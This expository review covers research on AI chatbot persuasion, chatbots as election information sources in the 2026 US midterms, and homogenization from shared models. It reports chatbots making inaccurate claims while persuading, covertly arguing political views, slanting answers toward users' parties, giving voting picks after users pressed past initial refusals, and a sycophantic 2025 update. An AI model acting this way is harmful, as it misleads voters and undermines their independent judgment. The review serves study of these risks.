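The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to focus on evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A developer could therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

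Telling models to concentrate on evidence made them more persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the newer of those two GPT-4o versions were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more convincing. More likely, a model pushed to make many claims runs short of true ones.

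A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Candidates in three elections

Many people have no firm opinion on housing or transport policy, so their views may be easy to change. Opinions about presidential candidates are a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, covers the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

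Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the American conversations lasted about six minutes. Supporters of Donald Trump who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Harris supporters moved a little more than two points towards Trump. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the shifts reached 10 points in Canada and Poland. Americans may have moved less because they had known Trump for years.

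David Rand of Cornell University, one of the study's senior authors, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed the vote they said they would cast that day, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. He cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they will. Only about a third of the American effect remained after a month.

Most of the claims that fact-checkers examined were accurate, though models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Checking each claim doesn't catch every problem, because a chatbot can also mislead with accurate claims by leaving others out, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out.

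### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A shift of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The chatbots used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows shifts in opinion compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

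| Who argued | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the chatbot that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the chatbot produced 294 words in less than a second. When the chatbot was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

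The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of material they provided, which participants were poor at checking. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the other side had made things up. The format also favored the chatbots, since everyone typed to strangers. Canvassers who work in person may do better on a doorstep.

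In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the chatbots' effect had shrunk by 60% every month, as GPT-4o's roughly did in the first month of the 2025 study, only about a thousandth of a point would have remained after ten months. The 60% and 1.9-point figures come from different experiments, but together they suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and a small part of it lasts.

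### Signatures and donations

Signing a petition takes more effort than marking agreement on a scale. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website, and they could give up at any point. Across the two experiments, with 14,779 people in the UK, a seven-minute conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

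Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign it (16.2 points). Combining all the techniques, including asking people to plan when and how they would act, was the most effective (23.7 points). Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore gain votes by getting its supporters to the polls without changing anybody's mind, and a survey of attitudes would not detect this.

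Donations followed a similar pattern in the contest with the canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the chatbot by 21. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the first one. Similarly, a vote counts even if the voter later changes his mind, so the effect on polling day matters more for an election than the effect ten months later.

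### Influence that nobody asked for

Researchers instructed the chatbots in these experiments to persuade, and participants knew the conversation was about politics, but people normally use a chatbot to get something done. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people wrote about social issues with help from an AI. The researchers had set the AI to lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants' views moved towards the AI's position on each issue, and they moved more than when the researchers presented similar suggestions as static text.

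A model may lean one way without being instructed to. *The AI's Poker Face*, a 2026 study of spoken conversations with about 600 people, included a version of the chatbot that had no instructions to take a side. It reports that opinions still shifted compared with the control group, especially among people who had disagreed with the model at the start. This influence matters for a large population because it could reach people who would never choose to argue with a chatbot, and because everyone who uses the same model may be pushed in the same direction.

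Participants in both studies had to write or talk about an issue the researchers had picked, so the studies can't show what happens when people choose their own subjects.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a test much closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people in three groups used a chatbot. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

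Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce it.

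One possible explanation is that people resisted the covert arguments. Another is that they seldom encountered them, since few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot while planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet. The average effect is the share of people who heard the arguments multiplied by the effect on each of them, so the same 0.034 is compatible with very different reactions:

| Share who heard the arguments | Implied effect on each of them (standard deviations) |
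|---|---|
| 9.4% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

In the top row, covert arguments work as well as the open conversation, and the average is small only because nine people in ten never heard them. In the bottom row, everyone heard them and hardly anyone changed their view. These cases can't be told apart from the averages alone, but the difference matters because low exposure could end within weeks if an election or a crisis made people ask about the policy, whereas resistance would still protect them.

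The two effects might also differ because an argument slipped into an answer about something else has less room for facts than a whole conversation, so it may be weaker. Timing could matter too if participants answered the final survey soon after the open conversation, because the effects of some covert arguments would have had weeks to fade.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for everyday use, whether users had little exposure to persuasion or resisted it. The argument is less reassuring when users raise the subject themselves, or when a chatbot steers the conversation towards politics, though users might notice the steering and object.

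### The difficulty of getting people to talk

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change in people who are made to see the message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether voters receive an argument and whether they then accept it. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026) cites these figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* and argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than a chatbot's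 ability to hold thousands of conversations at once might suggest.

Early campaign use also suggests that voters' attention is hard to get. One firm quoted in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* had sent over three million text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 messages. Even if each conversation moved a voter by ten points, the average effect would be just over a tenth of a point per message.

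In the November 2026 essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had such a powerful tool for persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This counts against very large effects. But opinion polls would not detect a swing of a few thousand votes in an electorate of a million, and it would be difficult to attribute such a swing in the results to any one cause.

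### From changed minds to an election result

A trial measures how much talking to a chatbot shifts individuals' views, but the effect on a population depends on how those shifts add up. If a million people each move by about ten points in random directions, independently of each other, the average moves by roughly 10 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.01 points. If they all move by a tenth of a point in the same direction, the average moves by 0.1 points, ten times as much, although nobody would notice the change in any one person.

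Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. If a whole country used it, supporters of the policy would become less keen and opponents less hostile, so much of the change would cancel out nationally. A company or government that wanted to steer opinion would push everyone the same way. The experiment's one-point effect could then matter in a very close vote, if the effect is real and if changes in attitudes towards a policy also change how people vote.

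An invented election shows how changed attitudes differ from changed votes. A million people vote, and candidate B leads candidate A by 504,000 to 496,000. Each voter has a preference from 0 to 100 and votes for A if it is above 50. A chatbot moves everyone it talks to by two points towards A. Only voters just below 50 switch to A, and each one-point band there contains 1% of the electorate. This rate of changed votes per point is close to that in the American part of the three-country study, where shifts of about two to four points went with one changed voting intention in 25.

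| What the chatbots do | Net votes moved to A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 100,000 voters | 2,000 | B wins by 4,000 |
| Reach 300,000 voters | 6,000 | A wins by 4,000 |
| Reach 300,000 voters a month early, with 40% of the effect left | 2,400 | B wins by 3,200 |
| Reach 300,000 voters, while a rival moves another 150,000 towards B | 3,000 | B wins by 2,000 |
| Move 300,000 voters in random directions | About 0 | B wins by about 8,000 |

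In the second row, 300,000 people change their attitudes but only 6,000 change their votes. That is enough to change the result, because each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A. In the last row, about 6,000 people also vote differently, but half switch each way, so the result stays within a few hundred votes of what it would have been. The example leaves out turnout, which the petition experiments suggest could matter as much as persuasion.

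Rival chatbots offset each other only if they reach similar numbers of persuadable voters. Equal access to the technology may not be enough to ensure this balance, since a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass from campaigns to the companies that supply their chatbots.

Even a balanced contest between chatbots may change voters' views. In the American experiment, people who talked to a chatbot that supported their own candidate became more attached to that candidate. If Harris supporters mostly chose a pro-Harris chatbot and Trump supporters a pro-Trump one, each candidate's total support might hardly change while the two camps moved further apart.

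People also react to one another. A persuaded voter may convince a friend or start an argument that puts the friend off, and a trial with scattered participants measures neither effect. If persuasion led to new policies, the public's thermostatic reaction could reverse part of the change in opinion.

### What warnings do

A short warning before a conversation can make people harder for a chatbot to persuade, at least in the laboratory. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one using GPT-4.1 and the other Grok 4.5. Some participants were told that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views, usually by arguing against them. Views changed 48% less among those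 who had been warned (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, so people seem to have become warier of the chatbot's arguments without rejecting the technology.

The estimate that the warning halved the change in views depends on the averaging method. People without a warning moved by 8.4 points, and the warning reduced this by 2.1 points, which would be a reduction of only a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently. The warning seems to protect people, but the size of the effect is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

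Other notices have had less effect. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policy. Some saw a label attributing the text to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by nearly ten points in all three groups, even though over 90% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels identified an author but did not warn that the argument might be one-sided, and such a warning may be what makes readers careful.

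In the writing study, however, telling participants about the AI's bias, before or after the task, made no difference. People who write an argument with an AI's help may think of it as their own, so a warning to distrust someone else's argument could come too late or seem irrelevant.

Warnings may also matter less when a chatbot corrects factual errors. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, which was still 9.1 points, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about half. A chatbot told to argue without facts reduced belief by only 3.8 points, so most of the effect seems to have come from the evidence. A warning that protected people from slanted political arguments could do harm if it also made them ignore good evidence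 about a vaccine. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research.

In these experiments, the participants who got a warning read it just before the conversation, and nobody knows whether it would still work after they had seen it a hundred times. If a warning halved a two-point shift among 300,000 voters in the invented election, 3,000 votes would move instead of 6,000, and B would win by 2,000. But a campaign trying to persuade people covertly has no reason to display such a warning, so it would have to come from someone else, such as a school, a regulator or the company that runs the chatbot.

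## Chatbots as a source of voting information in the 2026 US midterms

The persuasion experiments used chatbots that researchers had told to take a side. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans also consulted ordinary chatbots, mostly to find out about the candidates and check claims they had heard. Candidates, consultants and website owners knew this and began to write material for chatbots to read. A chatbot's answers could therefore improve or worsen even if its developer did not change the model.

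### How many people asked

Estimates of chatbot use for voting information range from 8% of adults to 40%. The lower figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. The higher figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonprofit, and researchers at the Carter Center, as reported in Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*.

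Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots to find information related to the elections. The other survey counted everyone who had used AI for at least one election task, and asking about particular tasks can remind people of a quick question they asked AI but wouldn't have thought of as research. Use also grew as the election approached. The higher estimate was 28% two weeks earlier, and over those two weeks the share who had used AI to look up candidates for Congress or governor rose from 14% to 25%.

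Other surveys gave figures in between. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). A survey for a foundation of political consultants, reported in Independent en Español's *¿Puede la IA ayudarte a votar?*, found that 20% of Americans used AI for matters related to politics, elections and voting. Some of these figures may leave out people who read an AI summary above their search results. According to Princeton University's technology policy centre (Princeton CITP, 2026), 65% of Americans see such summaries at least sometimes.

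Of the people in Pew's 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Only 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use had nearly doubled since 2024, from 6% to 11%, although 49% of adults had little or no confidence in information from AI.

### What ChatGPT answered in people's own accounts

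Most tests of chatbots use fresh accounts or send questions straight to the model, so they don't measure how what a chatbot remembers about its user affects its answers. Between 31 October and 3 November, the Princeton researchers instead sent questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

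A browser extension sent each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. Each question was repeated because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. If two answers with memory off differ by half a point, a half-point difference between memory on and memory off is not evidence that memory affected the slant.

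A week after the election, Princeton CITP (2026) repeated the audit with 167 users in the same states. The table gives slant in standard deviations (SD). Democracy Works is a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials, and Ballotpedia is an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in slant between memory on and off, beyond the usual variation | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
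| Shift towards the user's own party with memory on | 0.10 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Voting-advice answers that picked a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works | 78% | 0% |
| All answers that cited Ballotpedia | 38% | 10% |

The shift towards the user's party is small, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Before the election, turning memory on moved an answer at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The shift after the election could be chance (p = 0.07). ChatGPT's tone and the political leaning of its sources didn't change with memory, so the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasized. For example, memory lowered the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%, a measure that doesn't rely on an AI judge.

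The Princeton researchers warn that both analyses are preliminary and that the numbers may change. Their AI judges might also misplace the neutral point. Because the same judges rated all four answers, such an error should largely cancel out in comparisons of memory on with memory off, but it would remain in the absolute scores. On a set of news questions that appeared in both audits, the judges placed the average answer about 0.9 points on the Democratic side. If they were right, this common slant was roughly nine times as large as the personal one, and it pushed everyone the same way. But the judges could also rate an accurate answer as slanted if it describes a policy that has gone badly.

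ChatGPT picked candidates far more often after the vote, and most of its picks were Democrats. Half of the 34 cases occurred with memory off, so personalization doesn't explain the increase. The researchers had also changed the question from "Who should I vote for?" to "Who should I have voted for?", so they can't tell whether the date or the wording caused the increase.

Before the election, NPR reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots for recommendations (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). All five declined at first, but every chatbot except Google's Gemini produced a list when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again for candidates who matched their views. The Princeton audit did not involve pressing for an answer in this way, so its rate of 2 in 576 may understate how often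 people got a recommendation in a longer conversation.

### A website written for chatbots

Ben Torres Ezrick, a former executive at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, used AI agents to gather information on thousands of candidates for a website called the Ballot Brief. He hoped that both voters and chatbots would read it. For its investigation of the site, The Washington Post took an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties and asked several chatbots for a guide to every race there (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

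The site wrongly credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the claim. The site also merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one. The blogger Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about a political slant because Rumble is popular on the right. The errors the Post reported suggest carelessness more than partisanship, but even honest mistakes on one site can reach many voters if several chatbots rely on it.

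After the Post showed OpenAI its results, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4%. OpenAI said that it acts when people point out problems. But in the same week, Ballotpedia fixed faulty security settings that had been blocking ChatGPT, so some of the drop may have come from ChatGPT regaining access to a better source. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relied on established nonprofit guides in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

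Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, traced one chatbot error to a Georgia site whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop". He had put a county in the wrong congressional district, ChatGPT repeated the mistake, and he corrected his page after the reporters found him. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to name a district 48% of the time and named the wrong one in 22% of the rest, or about one in nine of all guides.

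### Candidates who edit the record

Consultants use the term "generative engine optimization" for writing pages so that chatbots will repeat them. The practice isn't always manipulative. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for the board of Denver's transit district who found that chatbots didn't recognize the office as a real one. He got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. Voters who asked chatbots about the race could then learn that it existed, which also helped his opponents.

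The 2025 race for governor of New Jersey suggests that candidates have less control over what chatbots say about them than the "immense amount" described by Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that recruits liberal candidates. In *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, published in Campaigns & Elections, a consultant gave the website of the Republican candidate, Jack Ciattarelli, one of the best scores of any campaign for how well it suited AI search. But when the consultant asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do about health care, the answer cited no pages from his website. Its sources included a union federation and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed his opponent.

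Chatbots' answers are probably easier to influence in small races. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they relied on chatbots for contests with little news coverage, where one or two pages may supply most of an answer. A candidate who publishes more gives a chatbot more material to use. Even in West Virginia's Senate race, ChatGPT told a voter that it had found less detail on immigration from the Democratic challenger than from the Republican senator.

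Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that tested seven chatbots, found that they generally cited less trustworthy websites when a question repeated an opponent's criticism of a candidate. When asked who was winning, the chatbots commonly cited betting markets, where someone with enough money could move the odds and so change what voters hear. The research came from Dewey Square Group, a consultancy that also helps candidates communicate with AI and so has an interest in showing that chatbot answers matter.

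### The loop, and what search engines went through

These cases form a feedback loop. Voters ask a chatbot, which searches public text for an answer. People with a stake in the answer find out which pages the chatbot uses and write similar ones, which changes the next answer. If someone notices a bad result, the developer changes which sources the chatbot uses, and the writers can adapt again.

The loop gets stronger as more people use the chatbot. Suppose a campaign spends $5,000 on web pages that shape one in five answers about its race. If 1,000 voters ask about the race, the pages reach 200 of them, which costs $25 per voter reached. If 50,000 ask, the pages reach 10,000, and the cost falls to 50 cents. A developer who checks the sources before the chatbot becomes popular may find nothing wrong with them, because nobody has had a reason to rewrite them yet.

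Website owners have adapted to search engines in much the same way since the 1990s. But a search page usually shows competing links side by side, while a chatbot combines its sources into one answer, so a reader may never notice that one source came from a campaign. This difference is easy to exaggerate. The consultant who tested the New Jersey websites recalls that voters who "did their own research" had mostly glanced at ten links and clicked on none.

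A page written for a chatbot also doesn't need human readers. The founder of Smarter.Vote, another small site built with AI, says AI systems have cited it 1.7 million times, far more than its number of human visitors. He thinks they cite it so often because it lists its sources. Listing sources is usually a good sign, but once publishers know that it attracts citations, they can add links to pages that nobody has checked, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

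Developers can weaken the loop by choosing sources themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works, which campaigns can't rewrite. This helps with registration deadlines and polling places, but it doesn't settle how a chatbot should describe a candidate's record. It also gives developers more power to decide which sources count. The Post still found serious errors after both partnerships had begun, and reporters alerted OpenAI to its reliance on the Ballot Brief only weeks before the election. Voters and candidates can't easily tell that the sources have changed until someone outside the company runs such tests.

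### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Some campaigns used their own chatbots to text voters. Vendors usually supply these chatbots with speeches and other material the campaign has approved, and keep them off the open web so opponents can't influence their source material. Few voters reply. CBS News reports that 23,000 texts for Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, led to about 400 conversations, or 1.7%.

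The campaign learns something from each conversation. One vendor's system scores every voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (enthusiastic supporter), and the campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again. Campaigns can also read full transcripts. Most states don't require campaigns to disclose that the texts come from an AI, but Parsi's campaign did. He also phoned many of the people the system rated as strongly opposed to him. A candidate who cared only about efficiency could use the same scores to stop talking to those voters.

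### What is known about votes

Nobody appears to have measured how many votes chatbots changed in 2026, so only a rough estimate is possible. If voters resemble the adults in Pew's survey, about 32,000 in every million asked a chatbot for suggestions on how to vote. If one in 25 of them switched, as in the American persuasion experiment, about 1,300 votes per million would have changed. The same calculation with the 25% who had looked up candidates in the other survey gives 10,000 per million. Both estimates are probably too high, since the experiment's chatbots were trying to persuade people. Switches in opposite directions would also cancel out, and a slant towards each user's own party would mostly confirm choices people had already made.

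In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good judged 13.9% of chatbot answers about how, when and where to vote to be outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% bad enough to mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers used a developer interface, but the nonprofit says it found similar results when it compared this with the public version. Republicans and Democrats used AI for election information at similar rates, so such errors would be more likely to lower turnout than to favour a party.

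The surveys published since the election don't show whether chatbot advice affected how people voted. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), only 1% named chatbots as their main source for the results, compared with 29% for television and 14% for search engines. But following results is a different task from choosing between candidates for a transit board. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey believed they had seen political content made with some AI. That poll measured what people thought they had seen, not whether a chatbot's advice had affected their vote.

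Democrats made large gains across the country, so a small effect of chatbots would be easiest to find in local races with few voters and little news coverage. But pollsters seldom survey those races.

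## One model advising many people: narrower expression and long-run lock-in

Voters who asked ChatGPT about their ballots shared an adviser with a large part of the world's population. OpenAI now reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Kotran, 2026, *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*). Advice that once came from thousands of different friends, teachers and accountants increasingly comes from a few models. If those models give similar answers, people's writing, ideas and choices may become less varied, which researchers call homogenization. People would also share the models' mistakes, though they might share accurate information too.

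### How similar the models' answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 real chatbot questions that have no single right answer. They picked 100 and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. To compare the answers, they turned each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. A similarity score of 1 means two embeddings match completely.

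In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a better comparison. The original paper compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are about 0.1 because the answers share neither topic nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat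 themselves. But neither team collected answers from people, and many people would probably also say that time is a river.

In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, while smaller numbers compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the models can offer alternatives. However, someone who asks once and gets a good answer has little reason to ask for another, and can't see that a neighbour got the same one.

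### What people write with a model's help

Similar answers would matter less if people ignored or rewrote them. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote short stories, and some could get ideas from a language model. According to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though readers got less variety across the stories.

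Models can also change what an essay argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and didn't sound like them. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those who let it write most of the essay may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

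A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert, so the researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes, and all three pushed the essays in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model correcting the grammar dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages", which turned the student's doubt into a plan to adopt the cars later.

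Research abstracts seem to be losing some variety too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that traces of an author's native language have weakened since language models came into use. They faded further when a model rewrote the abstracts. The study treats that result as an upper bound, because researchers don't usually have a model rewrite everything.

### Whether people stay alike without the model

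In all these experiments, the model helped produce the text, so they don't show whether people would still write more alike after they stopped using it. To find out, researchers could give some people a model for several months, take it away, and compare their new writing with that of people who never had it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people have begun to use typical chatbot wording in speech. This would be a sign of lasting influence, unless the speakers were reading from scripts that a chatbot had helped write.

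Online discussions could provide evidence on a larger scale but are easy to misread. An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike, relative to their previous trend, after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined about six million comments and traced most of the effect to length. The software used in the earlier study rates long comments as more similar than short ones, whatever they are about. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking, which made it look as if a trend towards greater variety had suddenly ended.

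Liu and Shu tested this explanation by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the earlier study's reported gap between conservatives and liberals. When the researchers compared only comments of similar length, the gap was no longer reliable. An apparent rise in similarity on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also came from text length.

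In the corrected figures, the two political camps converged between 2019 and 2022 but stopped converging before ChatGPT's release. Comments within each group became somewhat more alike after 2022 than the trend of the previous two years predicted. But two years is a short period for establishing a trend, and left-wing and right-wing users of the same forum changed in largely the same way, so something specific to each forum, such as a change in its topics, may explain the increased similarity better than chatbots do. These findings don't overturn the story experiment, whose effect Liu and Shu regard as genuine.

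### Shared errors and lost alternatives

Good advice can do harm when everybody gets it from the same source. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with a model in which two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff, who make independent mistakes, or an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, they will both overlook anyone it underrates, whereas if both use their own staff, the second firm may hire a good applicant whom the first one missed.

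Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when two firms can use the same hiring algorithm, each can be better off using it whatever the other does, even though together they hire weaker people than if neither had used it. This doesn't happen if the algorithm is accurate enough, because it then improves both firms' choices.

The same problem arises in a committee of three that decides by majority vote. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a chatbot is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that anyone who asks the chatbot adopts its answer.

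| Members who ask the chatbot | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 1 | 91.2% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 85% |

Anyone who asks the chatbot becomes more accurate. The first member to ask also makes the committee more accurate, because the other two can still outvote that member when the chatbot is wrong. Once two members ask, they always agree and so decide every vote, which makes the committee only as accurate as the chatbot. As with job-search advice in Denmark, the benefit depends on how many people get the advice.

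When many people rely on the same adviser, its errors can also affect them all at once. Suppose a million people ask whether they can safely combine two medicines, and any adviser has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. With independent advisers, about 10,000 people get bad advice. With one adviser for everyone, there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that all million do. The average number of people who get bad advice is the same, but hospitals could cope with 10,000 cases much more easily than with a million. But a widespread error may be easier to notice and fix, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025.

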